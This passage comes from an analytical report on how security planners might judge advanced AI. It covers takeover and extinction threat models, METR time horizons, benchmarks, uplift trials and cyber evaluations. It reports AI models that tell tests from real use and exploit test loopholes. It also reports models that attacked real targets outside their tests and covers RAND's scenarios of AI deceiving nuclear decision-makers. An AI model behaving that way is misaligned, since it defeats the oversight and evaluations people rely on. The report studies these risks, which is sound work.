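All this arithmetic multiplies what a single copy can do. A million copies of a model that writes excellent code but loses track of a month-long operation would still lose track of it. Quantity can make up for quality, however, when failed attempts are cheap and success is easy to check. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, gives an example from code-breaking. Half a dozen mathematicians on $20,000 a month each might come up with one promising idea a year, at a cost of about a million dollars. An AI system could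 generate and test a thousand ideas in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. At those prices, the AI would be worth using even if each of its ideas were a million times less likely to succeed.

The copying argument is much stronger for military problems like code-breaking, where ideas can be tested at once, than for problems like disarming a nuclear power. A general can test a disarming plan only by carrying it out, which was James Fearon's objection to wonder weapons. Even for problems where ideas are easy to test, Generous and colleagues say that no theory can predict what 100,000 AI agents on a supercomputer would discover, and that governments will have to run them to find out.

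### Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's versions

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI". In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he defines it as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do anything a person can do remotely with a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments, and it can work alone for days or weeks. A company could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

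Amodei's "country of geniuses" gives planners more information about ability than most definitions of AGI, because it covers scale and speed as well as skill, though not cost. The copying argument supports the large number of AIs, but Amodei assumes they would have the skill of geniuses, based on how steadily models have improved.

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), turned the same picture into a security problem. He asks the reader to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when a country of 50 million such geniuses appears around 2027, able to take ten mental steps for every one that other countries take. He says the adviser should worry that the country might have hostile aims, that terrorists might hire its people, and that a dictator or a company might use it to seize power. Amodei thinks the country would have a fairly good chance of taking over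 the world if it chose to. Even if it were peaceful, it could cause mass unemployment or destabilize the world by changing it too fast.

Amodei rejects the claim that powerful AI will inevitably seek power, because in his experience neat stories about how AI will behave often turn out to be wrong. He applies this caution to AI's motives more than to its abilities, even though nobody has any experience of what 50 million geniuses could do against governments determined to stop them.

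Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a narrower claim that is easier to test. He argues in his chapter on the "intelligence explosion" that AI has to automate only one job at first, AI research, which people do entirely on computers. Tom Davidson of Forethought, quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, compares the change to one family of top researchers growing into a city the size of New York. Aschenbrenner expects 100 million automated researchers to make a decade's worth of progress in a year or less, and to produce systems far more capable than any person. These systems would then solve robotics, speed up the rest of science and give their owner a "decisive and overwhelming military advantage".

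Aschenbrenner takes objections to the research stage seriously. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, and 100 million of them would have no more of it than a few hundred do now. His friend James Bradbury pointed out that tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning but contribute little to the leading models, apparently because they lack computers. Aschenbrenner replies that many of them worked on the wrong problems and none had access to the companies' accumulated know-how. He concedes that a million times more researchers won't make progress a million times faster, but thinks they could use the same computers ten times as well by avoiding bugs and choosing better experiments. The factor of ten is a guess, though he explains how he arrived at it.

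Aschenbrenner gives much less support for the military stage. He suggests that "perhaps some superhuman hacking scheme" could disable an enemy's forces, and cites Hernán Cortés's conquest of the Aztec empire with about 500 Spaniards. But Cortés also had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the population he was fighting. The example might show that a clever outsider can recruit people to fight for it, but it is poor evidence that superior technology alone is enough to win.

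Both men stand to gain if people believe them. Amodei's company sells AI, and Aschenbrenner launched his essays together with a fund that invests in AGI, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. This is a reason to check their numbers, which both have published.

### What extra intelligence cannot speed up

Amodei himself offers a good way to think about the limits of intelligence, which is to ask how much more of it would help with a given task and what else would run short. In his example, more pilots don't help an air force that has run out of planes.

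Experiments are the most obvious constraint. Cells grow at their own pace, and a scientist often has to see the result of one experiment before designing the next. Getting materials and building things also take time. Generous and colleagues note that work on the first Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take ten years. These delays protect a country from its rivals' new weapons, but they also prevent it from quickly fixing a weakness that a rival's AI has found in its existing weapons.

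Data can also run short. Amodei's example is particle physics, where brilliant people have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them. In military work, the measurements may exist but be secret. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows how quickly AI can advance when it has enough data. Generous and colleagues calculate that, at the rate of progress between 1994 and 2016, scientists would not have reached AlphaFold's accuracy until the 2070s. A cautious analyst in 2016 would have been wrong by about half a century. But AlphaFold learned from a public archive of protein structures that laboratories had spent decades filling, and there is no public archive of nuclear test data or submarine sounds.

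Laws and institutions slow progress further. In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), an economist agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress than Amodei does for this reason. A military planner also has to account for opponents who adapt, which Amodei left off his list of limiting factors, presumably because his essay was about curing diseases and reducing poverty.

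Amodei and Aschenbrenner both argue that an AI without a body could still act in the physical world by instructing people or taking over existing machines. Aschenbrenner expects a lack of good robots to cause a delay of a few years at most. RAND analysts have warned that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. Someone would first have to build and sell those robots, which would at least give some warning.

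### Slow adoption and human judgement

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the world to absorb AI slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, which does not mean they expect it to have little effect. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and the much longer period in which people and organisations learn to use those products. In slides of the same title, based on the essay, Narayanan stresses the "big gap between models and products". A navy with a million expert AI programmers would still need secure computers to run them on, officers who knew what to ask for, and someone to approve the results.

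Radiology fits this view. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55 percent more radiologists than it did in 2016. But hospitals adopt technology cautiously because they have to protect patients and satisfy regulators. A criminal gang can try a new hacking tool without anyone's approval, and Aschenbrenner argues that competition could force governments to drop their own restrictions on military production. Slow adoption is therefore more reassuring about a gradual shift in national power than about a sudden cyberattack.

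Adopting AI quickly can also be harmful. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that the first country to build advanced AI would gain the benefits gradually over years, while accidents and misuse reduced them, so a country that started later but managed the risks better could end up ahead. This is plausible as long as the leader cannot use its early advantage to stop the others.

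Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, makes the more basic objection that machines can't judge what matters, what is worth fighting for or what losses to accept. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) starts from the military decision cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Sensors can do much of the observing, automated weapons can do much of the acting, and AI can fill in missing information by prediction. But Lindsay thinks people still have to make the judgements because, in a phrase he takes from the philosopher John Haugeland, computers "don't give a damn". If he is right, more automation would make commanders depend more on human judgement.

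Even if Lindsay is right about judgement, the million programmers could still be dangerous, because a government could decide what it wanted and leave them to work out how to break into a rival's power grid. His argument works best against the idea that AGI would replace generals and presidents, and against plans that assume cleverness can settle a war. Opponents in war bargain by showing how much they are willing to suffer, and a cleverer adviser doesn't change that willingness.

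Lindsay also complains that stories about AGI contradict themselves. He quotes a book by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie in which AI leaves leaders unable to trust their best intelligence, yet lets machines kill with hardly any uncertainty. A planner can do little with a forecast that fits every outcome, so the complaint has force even if the book is describing several possible futures and only appears to contradict itself.

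Progress in 2026 contradicted some of the sceptics' claims. In November 2025 Lindsay described language models as machines that produce plausible text without regard for truth, and gave chess and Go as examples of the specific tasks at which AI beats people. Two months later Amodei reported that models were starting to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. By the end of 2026 AI systems had proved famous open conjectures, and computers had checked the proofs. A proof checker rejects text that is merely plausible, and the models that write such proofs also write software, so they are not limited to one task as a chess program is. It is also no longer true, at least in mathematics, that only the best people in a field can advance it.

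Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by the blogger oliviahelens, argues that events have refuted these predictions or soon will. Generous and colleagues cite a controversial Swiss study in which AI changed strongly held opinions about 15 percent of the time, far more often than people did. Changing an opinion is much easier than persuading an officer to betray a country, so the prediction about persuasion is in doubt but not yet refuted. oliviahelens concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor may be closer to right than wrong about how recognisable the labour market will be in 2035. The year's mathematical proofs did not depend on a laboratory, secret data or an opponent's mistakes, so they neither strengthen nor weaken the arguments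 about those limits.

### The bottleneck formula

Much of the disagreement comes down to how much of a job AI can take over. Aschenbrenner grants that if AI automates 70 percent of a job, the remaining 30 percent soon holds everything up. Computer engineers have a formula for this, known as Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the work that AI can do, measured by the time it now takes, and s is how many times faster AI does that share. Suppose a weapons project takes 100 weeks, and AI can do 80 percent of it 100 times faster. The 80 weeks shrink to 0.8, but the other 20 weeks remain, so the project takes 20.8 weeks and the speed-up is about 4.8. The figures here are purely illustrative, with s = 100 throughout:

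| Share AI can do (f) | Weeks left out of 100 | Overall speed-up | Limit if AI took no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20.8 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 5.95 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 50 | 100 |

Making the AI ten times faster would raise the overall speed-up only from 4.8 to 4.98 in the first row, but from 50 to 91 in the last. So someone can accept all of Aschenbrenner's claims about the number and speed of copies and still expect modest results. He is thinking of AI research, where he believes f will reach 1 within a few years, while Narayanan and Kapoor are thinking of the whole economy, where f is much lower.

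Counting tasks instead of time can lead to overestimating f. If AI can do 99 of the 100 steps in a project, but the last step is a field trial that takes half the time, then f is at most 0.5 and the project can go at most twice as fast. For the submarine, suppose design, software and paperwork took 30 percent (a made-up figure) of the eleven years. If AI did all of that instantly, the shipyard would still need nearly eight years.

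The formula treats f as fixed, although AI might raise it. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many obstacles over time, such as by inventing laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments. But more ideas could also lengthen the queue for testing. Aschenbrenner's own forecast allows for bottlenecks. He expects systems that can do more than 90 percent of AI research to speed it up at least threefold, whereas the formula would allow almost tenfold at f = 0.9 and s = 100.

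f may differ between attackers and defenders, which matters for the test of consequence. Suppose both sides have a million expert programmers. The attacker's programmers search for flaws in a power grid's software, which they can do almost entirely on a computer. The defender's programmers can find and fix the same flaws just as quickly, but the grid's operator then has to test each repair and perhaps shut down equipment to install it. If f were 0.99 for the attacker and 0.80 for the defender, the attacker would become 50 times faster and the defender less than 5 times faster. The advantage might go the other way if the defender got the model some months before the attacker, or if the software could update itself safely. Mitre's question does not specify any of these details.

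Researchers have begun to measure how much AI speeds up AI research, but nobody has measured f for military or weapons work. The people who run weapons laboratories, shipyards and cyber units are best placed to measure it because they know how long each step takes, and they would not have to define AGI first.

### RAND's study of human extinction

A planner can also start from a harm and work out what capabilities AI would need to cause it. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, did this with an engineer and a mathematician for the worst possible case, human extinction. Their report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, came out in May 2025, and Vermeer later summarised it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The researchers asked only whether AI could exterminate humanity, not whether it would try.

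The team's hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. One good counterexample would refute it, and they looked for one in nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. The collapse of civilisation didn't count as extinction. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the species, so the standard is extremely demanding. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. To leave only 4,000, it would have to spare no more than one person in two million.

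Vermeer's team considered three ways AI might cause nuclear weapons to be used. A government could give AI a part in launch decisions, AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could take control of the weapons without permission. The nine nuclear powers have more than 12,000 warheads, but the team judged that even if every one exploded, people are too numerous and too scattered for the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter to kill them all.

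Pathogens were harder to dismiss as an extinction risk. Vermeer writes that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with close to 100 percent lethality, but AI would still have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report's more guarded conclusion that the team couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and couldn't rule it out.

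The surprising case was climate change. Carbon dioxide alone would not make the Earth uninhabitable, but industry can make other gases that trap far more heat and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of these gases would be enough to do it, which is less than the weight of plastic that people produce in a year. The report calls this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of the hypothesis, but says it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

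In all three cases, AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running after the people who maintain its power stations and data centres had died. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could create a system with all four, perhaps by accident. But he opposes halting AI development because people would lose its benefits to avoid a very uncertain danger.

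In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory objects that a system far cleverer than the RAND team might find a fourth method the team missed. It adds that the system could take control without killing everyone, then take as long as necessary to kill the rest. As an example of surrender after limited deaths, it cites the 1940 bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about 1,150 people and led the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, to surrender.

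The first objection is correct, but no study of this kind could answer it. The second is more useful to a planner, though Rotterdam is a misleading example. The Dutch surrendered because a German army had already invaded and could bomb other cities next, so the number of deaths is a poor guide to how much force a conqueror needs. An AI without an army would need some equivalent. Still, a government has to worry about many disasters short of extinction. A nuclear war that left a hundred million survivors would be the worst failure of defence planning in history, even though it would confirm the team's finding.

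Few defence ministries, therefore, need the study's answer about consequence. Its analysis of ability is more useful, because Vermeer's team worked out what AI would have to do at each step and where it would get stuck. Planners could apply the same method to a smaller harm, such as a month-long blackout or the loss of a navy's communications, and then test whether current models have the required abilities.

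## Tests of general ability and trials of dangerous abilities

Anyone with access to a model can give it a task and see how well it does. Researchers test general ability with exams and with real work such as programming. They also run trials to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. The results are the best public evidence of what AI can do, but they depend heavily on which tasks the testers chose and whom they compared the model with.

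### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines length as the time a human expert needs. A model with a one-hour horizon might therefore take three minutes to finish a task that takes an expert an hour.

METR starts by timing people as they do software tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), describes how METR did this for 228 tasks, which range from looking up a fact to training a program that sorts data into categories. Professional engineers made timed attempts at the tasks, typically about four per task. METR took the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task completed once in one hour and once in four hours would count as a two-hour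 task.

AI models then attempt the same tasks without help, and a program marks the results. Each model gets about eight tries at each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR fits a falling curve to the results, which can be written as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate p, using a formula from METR (2026):

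horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose a model has a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours, and β is 1 to keep the arithmetic simple:

| Success rate required | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 99 percent | 24 minutes |
| 80 percent | 10 hours |
| 50 percent | 40 hours |
| 10 percent | 360 hours, or nine working weeks |

The relevant row depends on how serious a failure would be. The operator of a power grid would want a success rate of at least 99 percent before letting a model change the control software unsupervised, while a criminal who can try many targets and ignore the failures might accept 10 percent. The top and bottom rows are less certain than the middle ones because they depend more on the exact shape of the curve. Repeated attempts at a task help less than one might expect, since a model that fails once is likely to fail again for the same reason.

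### The latest time horizons and their errors

GPT-4, released in 2023, had a time horizon of about four minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The 95 percent confidence interval for the Opus 4.6 figure runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the lower end, Opus 4.6 would hardly have improved on Opus 4.5.

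On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues with longer and more open-ended tasks. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. Cotra put the average from 2019 to 2025 at a little less than two doublings a year, or less than fourfold growth.

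The ranges are wide mainly because METR has few long tasks and few people to time on them. The version of the test that METR introduced in January 2026 had 31 long tasks. METR had measured human times for only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest (METR, 2026). Paying several engineers to spend a week each on the same problem is expensive, and some of them will fail. Also, once a model solves nearly all the tasks, too few failures remain to show where its limit lies.

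In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the independent analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much these weaknesses matter by rerunning the analysis under different assumptions about the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. If METR's engineers were systematically faster or slower than typical engineers by as much as individual engineers differ from each other, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Counting the engineers' failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger engineers for the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

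Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem. Among tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This casts more doubt on the older part of the chart than on the recent part, since the latest models are far beyond 30 minutes.

A planner can therefore rely on the trend more than on any single figure. A planner can reasonably say that the time horizon on these tasks has been doubling every few months, but not that a model with a measured horizon of 40 hours is better than one with a measured horizon of 30.

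It is harder to tell whether the trend applies beyond software tasks that a program can mark. METR's update included some work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, however. METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

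Trials with ordinary office work support the same conclusion. OpenAI found that its models did worse on jobs its own employees had assigned than on METR's original tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six models on its own work. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. These results should not reassure security planners too much, because breaking into a computer is much more like METR's tasks than like Epoch's, in that the intruder knows at once whether it has worked.

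### FrontierMath and full scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that testers give to different models. In November 2024, Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote to be extremely hard. Leading models solved less than 2 percent of them at the time. By September 2026 they had reached 94 percent, according to Benjamin Todd's review of AI forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

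Researchers call a benchmark "saturated" when the best models get nearly everything right. Sarma and colleagues note that this often happens within two years, and FrontierMath took 22 months. They also warn of contamination, in which test questions end up in the training data and a model may reproduce an answer from that data instead of working it out. Epoch kept most of FrontierMath's problems private, so contamination is a less likely explanation for the high scores.

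A saturated benchmark can't distinguish a model that barely solves the hardest problems from one that solves them easily. Both score about 94 percent, and the remaining 6 percent may include flawed questions. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics in 2025 on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, so the test could not measure later progress in that subject.

A high score also doesn't show what a model will do next. FrontierMath's problems have definite answers that a computer can check, whereas research mathematicians have to prove things, often without knowing whether a proof exists. In 2026 AI systems proved famous open conjectures, but nobody could have predicted that from a score of 94 percent, which would have been the same if progress had stopped there. Epoch has since added FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of problems that were unsolved when Epoch chose them. There were no answers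 to leak, so a correct solution had to be new. In March 2026 Epoch confirmed that people using GPT-5.4 Pro had solved one of them, a problem about hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points).

Security planners should therefore ask for the date and ceiling of any benchmark. A chart that levels off near 100 percent may show that the test has no harder questions left, and the model's abilities may still be growing as fast as before.

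### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

The argument for very rapid progress depends on AI taking over AI research, which involves deciding what to try as well as writing code. Leopold Aschenbrenner guessed that automated researchers could use the same computers ten times as well as people do, partly by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured something close to this.

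Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight research problems, such as choosing the data to train a language model on, and kept them secret so they would not end up in models' training data. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI system wrote the code for every participant, so differences in programming skill could not affect the score. Each participant had 40 hours of computing on a single high-end chip. For comparison, they recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts attempted each problem without AI advice, and only the best attempt counted.

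The main score is a ratio:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs / computing time the model needs to reach the same result

If the expert took 40 hours to get a result that the model got in 20, the multiplier would be 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The model's attempts cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that.

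The quality of the final results improved much more slowly. When each model is judged only by its best solution, regardless of computing time, scores doubled every 14.6 months and the pace did not increase. So the models mostly got faster at reaching solutions that experts would also have reached. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the models' solutions by originality, and it found no component that was new to the literature. The experts' solutions contained nothing new either, so this is weak evidence that people have an advantage in originality.

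The models were worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from luck. Strong human researchers measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any gain smaller than that. The AI model Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

TasteVal's problems are also tidier than real research, because every participant could quickly check how good a solution was. When Jaffe and Sherburn repeated four of the problems with two models but withheld the scoring method, the models' multipliers fell by about half. With so few problems, that drop could be due to chance. They did not test whether models can pick a problem worth solving. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) came closer in *TASTE* by asking which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Experienced researchers agreed with each other about 77 percent of the time. The model Fable 5 agreed with them 60 percent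 of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent.

Aschenbrenner's factor of ten is therefore still a guess, but no longer an outlandish one. The best model beats good researchers at the part of the job that TasteVal covers, at about one thirtieth of the cost. The evidence that it can choose research directions well is much thinner, and choosing them might be the bottleneck.

### Uplift trials in biology

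Tests of general ability reveal little about whether a model could help someone build weapons, so researchers also test for particular dangers. The second *International AI Safety Report* shows how far experts agree about these dangers. More than 100 experts contributed, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, although the writing team decided the final content. In it, Bengio and colleagues report that AI's growing scientific ability has increased concern about biological weapons. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build such weapons.

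The cautious phrase "could not rule out" leaves open how much a model would help. An uplift trial is meant to measure this. Uplift is how much better a person performs a task with AI than with the other tools available, so every such trial needs a comparison group without AI.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial that the research non-profit Active Site ran in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. Active Site randomly divided 153 novices into a group that could use leading AI models and a group that had only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6 percent).

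With so few successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, for example, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the control group. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have hindered participants slightly or helped them considerably. Still, the trial is evidence against the idea that a mid-2025 model could turn most beginners into competent virologists within a few weeks.

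Another trial had a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Those with AI were about four times as accurate (confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). The models often did better alone than the novices who used them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

Together, these trials suggest that AI helps novices much more with problems on a screen than with work at a laboratory bench. This matters for the "malicious mentor" that Jim Mitre described to the Senate, because that fear depends on novices being held back by a lack of knowledge. In the laboratory, beginners with plenty of advice still mostly failed, presumably because they lacked practice. The result may not hold for models newer than those tested, which were from mid-2025. Newer ones might give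 better advice, or watch through a camera and correct mistakes as they happen. A trial with novices is also weak evidence of how much AI would help a trained biologist, who would start with more practical skill.

### Government tests of cyber operations

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests leading models for dangerous abilities, often before their release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from just over 10 percent in early 2024.

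Isolated tasks don't show whether a model can carry out a whole attack, so the institute also builds simulated networks. One imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to capture, starting with a search for a way in. In April 2026 the institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, on an Anthropic model that was not generally available. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

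The test compared Mythos Preview with other models, so it measured progress rather than uplift, which is how much faster a human hacker would be with the model than without it. This omission may matter less for a model that can finish an attack alone, since the attacker would need little hacking skill.

The simulated company also had no security team defending it, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. The institute therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended organisation. But many real organisations, such as small hospitals and local councils, are not well defended, and the simulation may be realistic for them.

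### From a successful trial to real harm

A real attack has many steps, and a trial usually covers only some of them. For a biological attack, someone has to form the intention, obtain materials, make the weapon, avoid arrest before the release, and release it effectively. If the steps are independent, the attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each step.

If a plot had five steps and a 60 percent chance of success at each (invented figures), the chance of completing all five would be 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. If AI made one step certain to succeed, the overall chance would rise only to 13 percent. If AI instead raised the chance at every step to 75 percent, it would rise to 24 percent. An impressive result on one step can therefore matter less than a modest improvement at every step, which is harder to notice in a trial.

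The number of people who try matters as much as their chance of success. If AI doubled the success rate and led ten times as many people to try, the expected number of successful attacks would be twenty times as high. An uplift trial can't measure how many more people would try, because the organisers choose who takes part. Trials also miss safeguards outside the model, such as companies' checks on orders for dangerous genetic material.

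Trials therefore predict harm poorly, and can overstate or understate it. They are mainly useful for showing which step is currently the hardest, so that a government can keep it hard. If novices fail at laboratory work, it makes sense to monitor laboratory training, equipment and materials as well as chatbot output.

### Capability thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set capability thresholds for when a model needs stronger safeguards, without relying on a definition of AGI. Each threshold describes a dangerous ability in one field, such as biology, cyber operations or AI research, and a model that reaches it is supposed to get more protection against misuse or theft. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Most of these commitments are voluntary.

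OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, has two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. This threshold is far more useful to a defence ministry than the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, because it specifies an action and a type of target. The UK institute's simulated network is a rough test for it.

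Two experts could still disagree about whether a target counts as reasonably hardened. Under the same 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decides. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also decide internally. A company that would have to delay a profitable product has a reason to find that its model falls just short of the threshold.

Companies have sometimes acted cautiously when test results were inconclusive. In 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which people without expert training wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent on average, compared with 25 percent for those with only the internet. Anthropic did not conclude that the model had crossed its threshold, but it couldn't rule this out, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards. This is a sensible way to handle an uncertain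 test because it gives an earlier warning than waiting until the company is sure of the danger, though it will also produce more false alarms.

A more serious weakness is that thresholds cover only dangers that someone has already thought of. Competent people also disagree about which of those dangers to include. In 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, meaning the use of AI to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. In the same year, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks.

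Separate thresholds can also miss abilities that are dangerous in combination. A model might fall below the thresholds for both cyber operations and manipulation, yet still be able to trick an employee into revealing a password and then complete the break-in itself. The idea of general intelligence still has some value here as a reminder that an attacker can combine skills that testers examine separately.

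Even so, thresholds are the most practical substitute for a definition of AGI so far. Planners could write their own thresholds based on what they have to protect. A navy might set one at the ability to break into its logistics software, and test new models against a copy of that software.

### Access, opponents and warning time

Tests are best at measuring ability, and they give planners figures for skill, cost and rate of improvement that no definition of AGI provides. They are less informative about scale, because testers usually run a model only a few times on modest hardware. Nobody has published a test of what a hundred thousand copies could do together against a defended country.

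Recognizing AGI depends on having access to the model. Outsiders can test a public model without relying on the developer's claims, but a company may use its most capable models internally before anyone else can try them. A company that gives evaluators access may still control what they can publish. Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had to take its conclusions largely on trust, because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

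Models are becoming harder to test. Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test could hide a dangerous ability, even without anything like an intention to deceive. A low score is therefore weaker evidence about a model's abilities than a high one. Breaking into a simulated network shows that a model can do it, but a failure may only mean that the model lacked the right instructions, tools or time.

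Tests are least informative to planners about consequences, since hardly any include an opponent who responds. To find out whether attackers or defenders gain more from a model, a planner would have to give it to both sides of an exercise, let them adapt, and compare the outcome with the same exercise without AI. That would be slower and more expensive than a benchmark, but military and cyber organisations already run exercises between attackers and defenders and could modify them.

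Tests give some warning if planners keep up with them. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments reconsider their assumptions when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help. A model with a one-week horizon is one or two doublings away from that, or about four to seven months at the current rate. However, that horizon is measured at a 50 percent success rate, which is a loose standard for completing a project. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI could "reliably" complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By November, METR's figure was about a working week. Much of the difference comes from METR's lower standard of success, but the models had also improved a lot in nine months. A ministry that updates its assessment once a year will spend much of the year planning against models that are no longer the best available.

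## What incidents and real-world use have shown

In July 2026, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each discovered that AI models they were testing for hacking skills had attacked real targets outside the tests. Because nobody had planned these attacks, they provide evidence that a trial can't about what models did when the barriers around them failed and how long people took to notice.

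### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

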